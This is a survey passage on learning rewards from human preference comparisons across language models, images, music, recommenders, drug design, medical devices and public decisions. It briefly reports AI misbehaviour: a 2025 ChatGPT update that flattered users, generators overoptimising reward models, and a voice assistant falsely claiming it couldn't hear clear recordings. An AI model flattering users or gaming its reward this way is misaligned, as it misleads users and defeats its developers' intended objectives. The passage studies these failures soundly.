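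OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training process in more detail. It still followed the outline of InstructGPT, with supervised training on ideal answers and then reinforcement learning, but some of the ideal answers now came from existing models. The reward combined many signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's written specification and popular with users. An April 2025 update upset the balance between these signals. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main reward signal, and OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people. Each of those ratings judged a single answer rather than comparing two. The account mentions side-by-side comparisons by users as one of the measures OpenAI checks in small trials before a release.

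OpenAI's 2026 documents are less specific. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data, and says that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes better alignment partly to changes in how it grades answers during reinforcement learning. Outsiders can tell from both companies' accounts that human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward, but not how much they still contribute.

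The case for automatic checks is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code, without relying on a rater's taste. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to check correctness doesn't determine what else to reward, such as style or the length of the reasoning, or how much to reward it.

Rubrics extend the idea to tasks without a single right answer. A language model marks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. This makes the objective easier to read than a reward model's parameters, but the reward's quality depends on the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge to reproduce the median mark given by several leading AI models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) builds its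 reward from rubrics, overall scores and automatic checks, and uses human comparisons, from three ordinary users, only to confirm that the results look sensible.

*C2* (2026) uses recorded preferences to train a rubric system in which one model writes criteria and another judges answers. The judge first decides whether the criteria are helpful or misleading, and ignores them if they are misleading. During training, it receives a reward when its final choice matches the recorded preference.

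## Images, music and recommendations

People's choices are the main evidence of whether a picture is attractive or a song is worth hearing, and people often disagree. No program can check these qualities the way programs can check mathematics and code.

### Images

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted the images for themselves. Users of its web app typed a prompt, saw two generated images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the process repeated until the user changed the prompt. In trials, this format led to better agreement between raters than showing four images or forbidding ties.

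The app recorded 968,965 choices by 6,394 users. The researchers used 583,747 of them to train a reward model called PickScore. They started from CLIP, a neural network that measures how well an image matches a text, and trained it further with much the same loss used for InstructGPT's reward model.

On 500 held-out choices, PickScore was 70.5 percent accurate, compared with 68.0 percent for human annotators. Guessing would score 56.8 percent, because the test gives partial credit for ties. Kirstain et al. call this performance superhuman, but the annotators were their friends and colleagues, who didn't know what picture the user had in mind. The 2.5-point gap could also be due to chance, given the 500-example sample.

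The researchers used PickScore to select images without retraining the generator. For each of 100 prompts, they generated 100 images, varying the random noise and adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. People preferred PickScore's choice to a random image generated from the unmodified prompt 71 percent of the time. PickScore tended to choose more attractive images than CLIP did, though they sometimes matched the prompt less closely.

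Changing the generator itself takes a different technique from the one used for language models. Diffusion models, the most common image generators at the time, start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Algorithms such as PPO need the probability of the finished image, which diffusion models don't provide. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) noticed that a reward model could usually tell good images from bad ones after 30 of 40 steps. So during training they stopped at a random late step, scored the image predicted from that point, and adjusted the generator's parameters directly to raise the score.

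The reward model learned from 136,892 comparisons by trained annotators, who agreed with one another about 65 percent of the time. People preferred the retrained generator to the original 59 percent of the time. With an alternative method, which repeatedly trained the generator on its own highest-scoring images, the win rate against the original fell each round, from 50 percent to 31 and then 21 percent.

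The two groups disagree about whose choices to collect. Xu and colleagues gave annotators written criteria, including fit to the prompt and harmlessness, and criticised Pick-a-Pic for relying on "noisy online user clicking". Kirstain and colleagues replied that hired workers have no picture of their own in mind. PickScore beat ImageReward by 70.5 to 61.1 percent on the Pick-a-Pic test, but that test consists of app users' choices, so it favours a model trained on them. Users' choices can also reflect preferences that a developer doesn't want. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that training on PickScore may make a generator produce more sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

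More recent datasets are larger and have stricter checks. *HPSv3* (2025) gathered 1.17 million comparisons. For the main dataset, annotators first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and 9 to 19 annotators then judged each pair. The researchers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' verdict exceeded 95 percent. This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it removes many of the pairs on which tastes differ.

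### Loss of variety

A person comparing two images can't tell whether the generator's last thousand images all looked alike. If the KL penalty is weak, the generator can end up producing only one style because it scores slightly higher than the others.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on FLUX, a leading image generator. After being trained on HPS-v2.1, a reward model fitted to human choices, FLUX drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people and did not follow requests for black-and-white pictures. The table shows the reward model's score and measures of how well the images match their prompts and cover the requested art styles.

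| Reward used in training | Reward score | Prompt accuracy | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.133 |
| Corrected HPS-v2.1 | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 |

Adding CLIP's score for fit to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy, but only part of the variety.

The correction in the last row targets HPS-v2.1's bias toward smooth, glossy images, which it scores higher than people do. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. They had a program learn an adjustment to the reward model's internal representation of the prompt, rather than choosing such words by hand, and trained the generator on the adjusted scores. The last two rows of the table have the same reward score and prompt accuracy, but the correction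 gave nearly twice the style coverage.

The training algorithm also differed between the two rows and may account for some of that gain. The researchers designed the variety test themselves.

### Video

Reward models for video have to judge movement as well as appearance. *IsoVRBench* (2026) made videos worse in controlled ways, such as using fewer generation steps or reusing frames, and tested whether nine reward models could pick the better version. People picked it 84 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the fault, and did better than the best reward model on every fault. The reward models typically did worst on reused frames, a fault that may not be visible in any single frame.

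People agreed much less when they compared videos from three trained generators. Over three rounds of judgments on the same 240 comparisons, they agreed 59 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. People can therefore reliably spot a known fault and still disagree about which of two competent videos is better.

Some researchers have responded by dividing the single score into parts. According to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), video reward models now assess qualities such as physical plausibility and whether a character's identity stays the same. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) predicts a distribution of scores on several qualities, because a single number hides both the trade-offs between the qualities and the uncertainty in people's judgments.

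### Music and speech

Researchers applied preference learning to sound later and on a smaller scale. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, reviewed about 500 papers and found that only 30, or 6 percent, applied preference learning to audio. The 500 came from a search for terms such as "audio" together with "preference learning", plus works those papers cited, so the 6 percent is not a share of all audio research. Half of the 30 were about recognising emotions, mostly in speech, and only three were about generating music. The search dates from March 2025, and several music systems have appeared since.

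Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) trained one of the three, Google's MusicRL, on choices by users of MusicLM, an earlier text-to-music generator. For each prompt, users received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one. They had no instructions about what to listen for. The researchers counted a choice only if the user had played both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

The reward model predicted 60 percent of held-out choices. This is low, but the researchers also agreed with the users only 60 percent of the time when they judged 156 of the pairs themselves. A reward model trained from scratch did no better than chance, so they built theirs from MusicLM, which had already been trained on music.

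The researchers tested the trained generators on 101 prompts, with three experienced listeners scoring each pair of clips. Leaving out ties, the version trained on users' choices beat MusicLM 74 percent of the time. A second version instead used a reward that combined an automatic measure of fit to the prompt with a sound-quality score learned from ratings, and it won 83 percent of the time. The best version trained first on those two scores and then briefly on users' choices, and it won 87 percent of the time.

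Cideron and colleagues also examined what influenced users' choices. Users preferred the clip that fitted the prompt better, according to the automatic measure, only 51.6 percent of the time, and the clip with better sound quality 53.3 percent of the time. Removing the prompt from the reward model's input did not significantly change its accuracy, but cutting the clips to a few seconds lowered it to about 56 percent. Users therefore seem to have responded mostly to how the music developed. Their choices contained little information about whether the music matched the prompt, and training on them slightly reduced that match. The generator also began to overoptimise the reward model within 2,000 training steps, whereas the other two scores took about 10,000 steps to optimise.

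More recent systems deal with the missing information in several ways. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate reward models for musicality, lyric accuracy and fit to the prompt, each trained on its own human comparisons. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) relies on a small number of expert judgments. Music specialists ranked clips in groups of four, partly by fit to the prompt, and the developers kept only the best and worst of each group, which gave about 2,000 pairs for DPO. Human comparisons may not always be worth their cost, however. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) collected 32,000 human-labelled pairs and found that they worked no better than the same number of pairs chosen by automatic scores. Most measures in that test were also automatic, so it may have missed some of what the human choices added.

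Public reward models for music have also improved. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) combined four public datasets into about 17,500 training pairs, and its model predicted 70.9 percent of held-out choices. Accuracy was 67 percent on the largest dataset but 91 percent on one where the researchers kept only pairs with clearly different ratings. In another dataset, the raters never saw the prompts, so their choices don't measure whether the music matched the prompts.

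The same group then found a flaw in TuneJury when they used it to train a generator of instrumental music. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the generator received each training clip's score as an extra input, so that users could later request high-scoring music. TuneJury's scores partly depended on whether a clip contained singing, so the generator learned to insert voice-like sounds, which raised the score but made the output less like real instrumental music. Removing the vocals from the training clips before scoring them greatly reduced the problem, although the researchers still had to filter out occasional traces of voices afterwards.

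Speech systems have learned similar shortcuts. Broukhim and colleagues describe Step-Audio, a voice assistant that learned to say it couldn't hear, or to ask users to repeat themselves, even when the recording was clear. Its developers labelled these replies as bad and added them to the reward model's next round of training. Another system, Seed-TTS, spoke more slowly and pronounced words too carefully. Its rewards came from automatic measures, including how accurately a program could transcribe the speech, so human comparisons did not cause this failure.

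Judgments of speech can be reliable if enough people make them. *Same Words, Different Judgments* used 100 prompts to compare ratings of the same content as text and as audio. In both forms, combining the judgments of about nine raters gave good reliability. That is many more than most projects can afford for each pair.

### Recommendations

A recommender system has far more data about people's behaviour than a music generator, but little of it shows whether a particular recommendation achieved what the company wanted. For example, if someone returns to a video app more often this month, no one can tell which of hundreds of recommendations was responsible. A reward given only when the user returns would be too rare for the system to learn much from it.

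Xue, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, proposed comparing stretches of users' histories instead. For example, a rater prefers a history in which a user opens the app more and more often and watches more each time to one in which a user gradually stops using it. The program then uses these judgments of long histories to fit a reward for each recommendation, as Christiano and colleagues did for each step of a robot clip.

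The researchers tested it on months of records from about 100,000 users of a short-video platform. They took 20,000 pairs of histories, each 100 recommendation requests long. A script, not a person, compared the histories by checking whether each user had watched more per visit, or returned sooner, than that user's own average. The system scored 21 percent higher than the best of seven other training methods on viewing per visit and 55 percent higher on frequency of visits. These scores are estimates from old records, and the researchers did not try the system on live users.

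The experiment supports the idea that comparing histories can spread a rare signal over many steps, but it doesn't show that the learned objective matches what users want. The script picked the user who used the app more, without accounting for whether they enjoyed the videos or found them worthwhile. Two histories can also differ for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, such as one user being on holiday.

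Clicks are much more common than returns, but treating a click as a preference for that item over the others on the page can be misleading, because the user may never have looked at the others. Suppose a site lists two equally good songs. Everyone notices the first, only half notice the second, and each user clicks at random on one of the songs they noticed. The first song gets 75 percent of the clicks, and the Bradley–Terry model scores it 1.10 points higher than the second.

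Randomising the order removes the first song's advantage, but some users still click without comparing the two songs. If 80 percent of people would prefer song A after noticing both, A would get only 65 percent of the clicks, and the fitted gap would be 0.62 instead of 1.39. Google avoided this problem in MusicRL by counting only users who had played both clips. Those clips also came from the same prompt. A recommender usually shows only items it already predicts the user will like, so its clicks provide no evidence about the items it left out.

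Recommenders have an advantage over most of the image and music systems because they try to suit each user separately. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns a kind of average taste. Image researchers have started to fit personal objectives too. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the Pick-a-Pic data, which record who made each choice, to fit a separate objective for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons. It tests each objective on 50 of that user's own choices, so a difference in taste between two users no longer counts as an error.

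## Molecules, designs and medical devices

A patient trying out settings on an implant may manage only one comparison a day. Learning the patient's whole objective would waste comparisons, because the system only has to find one of the best options. Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches for such an option using only comparisons. It uses a probabilistic model of the objective, usually a Gaussian process, to choose each pair to compare.

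### How the search works

Suppose an animator wants the right speed for a puff of smoke, on a scale from 0 to 10. Before the first query, the Gaussian process gives every speed an estimated score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The designer also decides how closely the scores of nearby speeds go together. In this example, the correlation between the scores of speeds x and x′ is

e^(−(x − x′)² / 10)

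which is 0.90 for speeds one unit apart and 0.03 for speeds six units apart.

The animator watches smoke at speeds 2 and 8 and prefers 2. In Thurstone's model, with a suitable choice of units, the chance of that answer is Φ(s(2) − s(8)), where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. Bayes' rule combines this chance with the starting estimates:

| Speed | Estimated score | Standard deviation |
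|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −0.45 | 0.89 |

The estimated score of speed 3 rises almost as much as that of speed 2, although the animator has never seen speed 3. Speed 5 is equally far from the winner and the loser, so its estimate doesn't change. After many comparisons, the exact update has no simple formula, and programs often approximate it by finding the most probable set of scores and fitting a bell curve around them.

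The program then chooses the next pair. One option is usually the current best, meaning the one with the highest estimated score so far. The other is the challenger with the largest expected improvement:

improvement = (μ − μ⁺) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), where z = (μ − μ⁺) / σ

Here μ and σ are the challenger's estimated score and standard deviation, μ⁺ is the estimated score of the current best, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Suppose the current best has a score of 1.0. A challenger with an estimate of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11. A challenger with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0 has a higher expected improvement, 0.20, so the program tries it first. The program repeats the update and the choice until the animator is satisfied.

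*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes an experiment that compared expected improvement with two other rules for choosing which option to show next. Five people searched for a target image among pictures of 38 materials that a computer graphics designer might use. At each step they saw two images and clicked the one more like the target. They found the target after an average of 8.6 clicks with expected improvement, 17.9 when the program picked the option whose value was most uncertain, and 18.4 when it picked at random. The uncertainty rule probably did badly because it favoured extreme settings, which reveal little about the others.

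*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) fits a Gaussian process to pairs of options to learn directly which option wins each comparison, instead of giving each option a score.

### An early design tool

Computer-generated smoke suits this kind of search because animators can recognise the smoke they want but struggle to set the numbers that produce it. Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010) built the tool described in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design* after finding that their own smoke program had 12 parameters that interacted in unintuitive ways.

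They showed people a target animation and asked them to find it by adjusting four of the parameters through the tool. The table compares four versions. "Smoothness" stands for the settings that control how fast scores change with each parameter. Distance from the target is measured with every parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Version | Rounds | Animations watched | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
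| Pairs, smoothness set by an expert | 12.4 | 22.7 | 0.44 |
| Pairs, smoothness learned from earlier users | 8.5 | 14.4 | 0.36 |
| Four at a time, smoothness learned from earlier users | 7.6 | 24.9 | 0.22 |
| One at a time, rated from 0 to 1 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.31 |

Pairs required the least watching, and groups of four gave the most accurate results. The ratings version ended slightly closer to the target than either version with pairs, although Brochu and colleagues conclude that ratings did worse in accuracy as well as in effort. The results varied so much between sessions that these differences in accuracy mean little, but the saving in effort is much clearer.

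A single session produces too few answers to show how smooth a person's objective is, and the smoothness settings greatly affect the search. Brochu and colleagues therefore estimated these settings from the sessions of everyone who had used the tool. They also used those sessions to learn which regions of the parameter space tend to produce good smoke. In a second experiment, people looked for an animation they had only imagined. The average search fell from 11.25 rounds to 6.5 when the tool used this extra knowledge, but all 15 sessions that used it came after the 15 that didn't, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

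Novices who had to set all 12 parameters by hand became so frustrated that the researchers stopped that part of the experiment after three sessions.

Engineers have since used the same kind of search to adjust machines to their users. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) applies it to the program that plans an automated car's movements, because collecting passengers' opinions of different drives is slow and expensive.

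### What medicinal chemists prefer

Chemists looking for a new drug must repeatedly decide which molecules are worth making. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), Choung, Vianello and colleagues tried to learn this judgment from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. The resulting software is called MolSkill.

The researchers deliberately kept the question vague. They asked the chemists to imagine an early stage of drug discovery and pick which of two molecules they would follow up. The answers could reflect how drug-like a molecule looked, how easy it would be to make, or just a gut feeling.

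Two preliminary rounds tested whether there was anything consistent to learn. Nine chemists took part in the first and 14 in the second. Each round had 200 different pairs and repeated 20 of them in a new order and position on the screen. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Between chemists, kappa was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. If chance agreement is 50 percent, two chemists picked the same molecule about 70 percent of the time in the first round and 66 percent in the second. People who rate chatbot answers agree at a similar rate. Chemists agreed more often with their own earlier answers, with a kappa of about 0.6 in both rounds.

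After the first round, chemists complained about pairs in which both molecules contained clearly toxic groups. The researchers removed such molecules, but agreement was lower in the second round. An older experiment, reported in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012), suggests a possible reason. Nineteen chemists selected promising fragments of molecules from about 4,000. They agreed little, and mostly about what to reject. Removing the obviously bad molecules may therefore have lowered agreement by removing some of the easiest choices, although the two MolSkill rounds also involved different numbers of chemists.

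In the main stage, the chemists made more than 5,000 comparisons over several months. Each pair went to only one chemist, which covered many more molecules than repeating pairs would have. The program treated all the chemists as a single rater, so differences in their taste were averaged out. After every 1,000 answers, it chose the next batch from the pairs whose score gap was most uncertain, while avoiding too many comparisons between similar groups of molecules. A neural network learned the scores with the same loss as other reward models.

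Choung and colleagues evaluated the model's predictions with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Given one pair in which a chemist chose the left molecule and another in which a chemist chose the right, AUROC is the chance that the model's prediction favours the left molecule more strongly in the first pair than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. On comparisons held out from training, AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 answers to above 0.74 with 5,000, and it was still rising when data collection ended. On the answers from the preliminary rounds, it levelled off at about 0.75 after three batches.

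The researchers also tested whether MolSkill's score captured anything that existing formulas miss. It correlated only weakly with standard measurements of molecules, with no coefficient above about 0.4. It also separated approved drugs from a random sample of computer-generated molecules much better than QED, a widely used formula for drug-likeness. But the approved drugs were considerably larger. When the researchers excluded the larger drugs, QED also separated the groups well, and for the very smallest drugs both scores were close to chance. Much of MolSkill's apparent advantage in this test may therefore come from the difference in size.

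The researchers also had a program generate 500 molecules with good scores and 500 with bad ones. The good ones looked like reasonable drug molecules, and many of the bad ones had long floppy chains or reactive groups. But when the search pushed scores past about 9, near the limit of the scores in the data, some molecules became odd or chemically impossible. Choung and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, saying the generator had reached kinds of molecule absent from the network's training data. They advise constraining the search or stopping it near that limit.

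Novartis chemists now use MolSkill to filter candidate lists that are too long to examine by hand. The score predicts which molecules chemists will like, not which ones will work. Kutchukian and colleagues found that most chemists' selections depended on only one or two properties, and that chemists were often unaware of which ones. Comparisons can thus reveal preferences that experts can't describe, but the learned objective will also include any habits unrelated to whether a drug will work.

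### Finding known drugs in a library

MolSkill's chemists judged molecules without a particular target in mind. In a real project, the target matters, and so do trade-offs between properties. Adding a bulky group can make a molecule bind more tightly but dissolve less easily. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, had a chemist compare molecules while seeing their properties. Their system, CheapVS, used the answers to choose which molecules to examine next.

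It was tested on two proteins with many known drugs: EGFR, a target in cancer treatment, and DRD2, a dopamine receptor in the brain. For EGFR, the properties were binding strength, weight, tendency to dissolve in fat, and how long the molecule lasts in the body. For DRD2, they included the predicted risk of liver damage and the ability to enter the brain. Estimating binding strength takes the most computation, because a program has to fit each molecule into the protein.

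CheapVS began with a random 1 percent of a library of 100,000 molecules and examined another 0.5 percent in each of ten rounds. The chemist answered 2,200 queries over a full run, which took about 10 hours. A Gaussian process with the Bradley–Terry model learned an objective over the properties from these answers. In a separate test on 1,200 human comparisons, this model predicted about 80 percent of held-out answers, with an AUROC of 0.90.

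After examining 6 percent of the library, the best version of CheapVS had found 16 of 37 known drugs for EGFR and 37 of 58 for DRD2 (the paper's conclusion gives 36 of 57). Picking molecules at random would find about two for EGFR and three or four for DRD2. A search for binding strength alone found 22 percent of the EGFR drugs, compared with 43 percent for CheapVS. After about 1,200 molecules, the binding-only search had found none of the DRD2 drugs, while CheapVS had found more than 60 percent.

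This test was retrospective, so chemists already knew the drugs it found. The chemist could see the structures and may have recognised some of them or their relatives. The researchers also chose properties to suit each target and checked that these properties distinguished known drugs from other molecules. The binding-only search ignored those properties, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the chemist's judgments and how much from considering more properties. The study also had only one chemist, two runs for EGFR and one for DRD2. A stronger test would use the method to select new molecules, then make them and measure their effects.

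More recent work tries to reduce the number of such laboratory rounds, each of which can take one to three months. *Scientific Discovery Under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (Wijaya, Lo and colleagues, 2026) combines measurements with comparisons from several sources. An easily queried source, such as a set of rules, compares every eligible pair. A more reliable source, such as an experienced scientist, compares only the pairs where an answer should improve the estimates most. The Bradley–Terry model keeps the measured molecules at their measured values, so the scale of the scores is no longer arbitrary.

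In simulated campaigns on 14 drug datasets, their system, PRISMS, chose ten molecules to measure in each round. It needed 11.1 rounds on average to find five of the ten best. A standard Bayesian search needed 19.3, but it used only measurements and had no access to the comparisons. PRISMS also did better than competing methods on datasets of 3D-printed structures, dye lasers and battery chemicals. The reliable source of comparisons was a program that had the right answers and gave the wrong one 25 percent of the time. Wijaya and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments are retrospective and that real experts may have biases their simulations leave out.

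### Hearing aids

With a medical device, the person answering the queries is also the one who will use the device. A standard hearing-aid fitting uses a formula to turn a hearing test into an amount of amplification at each pitch. Nearly half of users are dissatisfied with their fitting, according to *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (Tasnim, Ni and colleagues, 2024). People with the same test results can want different sound. Paired comparisons are a popular way to learn these preferences because the listener only has to remember two sounds.

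The reviewed studies of hearing-aid settings are small, but most found that people preferred the personalised settings. In one, a reward model learned from 210 comparisons, and five people with hearing loss preferred its settings to the standard ones in a test on 60 sentences. Two others, with ten participants each, used inverse reinforcement learning to infer an objective from comparisons. In both, participants significantly preferred the personalised settings and recognised words in noise about as well as before. *Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization* reports that people chose the personalised version about ten times as often as the standard one.

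SoundSense Learn asks users to compare pairs of sound settings in a smartphone app and searches for the setting they like best. In a laboratory test with 20 people and 12 everyday sound scenes, it significantly improved ratings of sound quality. The effect on comfort varied between scenes, and speech clarity did not improve significantly.

Preferences can also change with the situation. In another study, 20 people compared two amplification settings and liked them equally well overall, but they preferred the first for soft speech and the second for cafeteria noise. A single objective fitted to all their answers would give both settings the same score, even though the best device would switch between them.

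The main obstacle in clinics is time. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* cites a survey of 251 audiologists in which 58 percent set noise reduction to the manufacturer's default and 38 percent relied on their own expertise. With an app, users can make the comparisons outside the clinic. Researchers have also reduced the number of comparisons needed by starting from other people's answers, much as the animation tool did, or by dividing the possible settings into a limited number of presets for the user to compare.

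### Spinal-cord stimulation

Electrical stimulation of the spinal cord can restore some voluntary movement to people with paralysed legs, but an implant with 16 electrodes has trillions of possible settings. In *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation*, Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021) personalised the settings for five people in the E-STAND clinical trial, all of whom had lost voluntary leg movement at least a year earlier.

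Clinicians first chose the electrodes by watching for movement and measuring muscle activity. The program then searched for the best frequency and pulse width. Participants used one movement setting a day at home and did a leg exercise with it. In the evening, they compared it with the previous day's setting. They could also compare it with other settings from the same month. They did not know the frequency or pulse width.

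Clinicians could reprogram the implant only at monthly visits, so the program had to plan weeks of queries at once. It prioritised settings with a high upper confidence bound, which is the estimated score plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It simulated the likely answers as it added each setting, to avoid a batch of near-duplicates. In a typical month with nine movement settings, six were new and three had already worked well. The researchers included those three for ethical reasons, because participants had to live with each setting for a day. The month's schedule included comparisons of the most promising settings with one another and with all the rest.

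Each participant supplied at least 220 comparisons. The models predicted 71.5 percent of held-out answers on average, and did better for participants who had answered more queries. In a later test, participants tried nine or ten settings in a row, with a 30-second exercise for each, and then repeated them in another order. The models predicted 62 of the 96 new choices (65 percent), which is significantly better than chance, although accuracy was below 50 percent for one participant. The change of task may explain some of the drop, since a setting that suits a whole day may not feel best for half a minute.

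Sensors on the leg measured movement independently of anyone's opinion. Movement strength increased with preference score up to about 70 percent of the way along the preference scale, then levelled off. Zhao and colleagues suggest that participants also cared about comfort, precise control and fewer spasms, which the movement score did not capture. Participants' ratings of their physical health, psychological health and surroundings improved during the trial, but its design can't separate the effect of better settings from that of practice and more than a year of stimulation.

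Participants also controlled the strength of the current. A later paper from the trial, *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives*, gives a range of 2.9 to 16 milliamps. Two comparisons of the same pair of settings could therefore use different currents, which adds noise to the answers.

*Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a review of such implants, compares the procedure to trying on glasses and warns that patients' conditions and needs change over time. The movement scores in E-STAND rose for about seven months and then fell slightly. One explanation from Zhao and colleagues is that participants first wanted large movements and later worked on finer, more controlled ones. If so, some comparisons in each model reflected what the participant had wanted months earlier.

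## Public decisions and raters who disagree

People tuning a hearing aid or an implant choose for themselves, but raters in public decisions choose for other people, such as patients waiting for a kidney. These raters often disagree about who should come first, so someone has to decide how to combine their choices.

### Who gets a kidney

A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing but incompatible donor. Two patients can swap donors if each patient's donor is compatible with the other patient. A program searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. In the United States, a committee sets the priorities between patients.

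In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to learn such priorities from ordinary people. They first asked 100 online workers which characteristics should count. The most common answers were age, health habits such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 workers then each compared all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problems. The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted one Bradley–Terry score to each type of patient.

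Workers chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94 percent of the comparisons that included that patient, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6 percent of the comparisons that included that one. The program used the scores only to break ties between sets with the maximum number of transplants, because the workers had never judged whether two patients of one type should come before three of another.

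In simulations of five years of matching, the program matched about 62 percent of patients whether or not it used the scores. When it used them, it matched the most popular type of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the change was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match.

The size of a score is hard to interpret. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives the young patient nine times the weight, but nobody has said that the young patient matters nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues therefore tried nearly equal weights that kept the same order, and the matches hardly changed. The order was enough to break ties, but the sizes of the weights would matter if the program had to weigh two patients against three.

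The project did not go beyond simulation. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange. That would require input from patients, donors and surgeons, and would have to allow for more than two possible ages.

### Where donated food goes

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with the people a decision would affect. They partnered with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations.

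The 23 participants included staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and other features. The program used Thurstone's model to fit a separate weighted-feature objective to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and keep whichever version represented them better.

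Lee and colleagues report that 10 of the 15 people who chose between their written rules and the learned version kept the learned version. One manager kept his written rules, even though they matched only 76 percent of his answers and the learned version matched 90 percent, because he thought policy should come from principles. The two methods could also produce different priorities from the same person. One staff member emphasised poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared pairs, a task that reminded her of daily operations.

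For each donation, the program ranks all the eligible recipients by each participant's objective, then combines the rankings with a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, a voter's favourite gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. If one voter ranks them a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then a has 2 points, b has 3 and c has 1, so b wins.

All but one of the participants thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave the charity's staff 46 percent of the vote, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent.

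Lee and colleagues tested the resulting program on records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 when one receives them all. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' decisions and 42 for the program's. The program also sent more food to poorer areas, and its median trip was 5.5 miles, compared with 6.15 for the dispatchers. The researchers next planned a field trial in which a dispatcher would make the final choice from 12 recommendations. The people who eat the food had no direct vote, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about its operations. Staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests.

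### Dilemmas for driverless cars

The largest of these projects used answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors. They fitted each visitor's answers with a set of weights on features such as the number of people in each group, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. They then averaged all the visitors' weights into one objective, because consulting 1.3 million separate objectives would take too long in an emergency.

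Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once voters' models have been averaged into one, the Borda count and all the other common voting rules give the same outcome. The choice of rule then doesn't matter, because the averaging has already settled the disagreements. Averaging also gives more influence to voters who answer consistently, because the size of a person's fitted weights depends partly on their consistency, as with the Bradley–Terry model.

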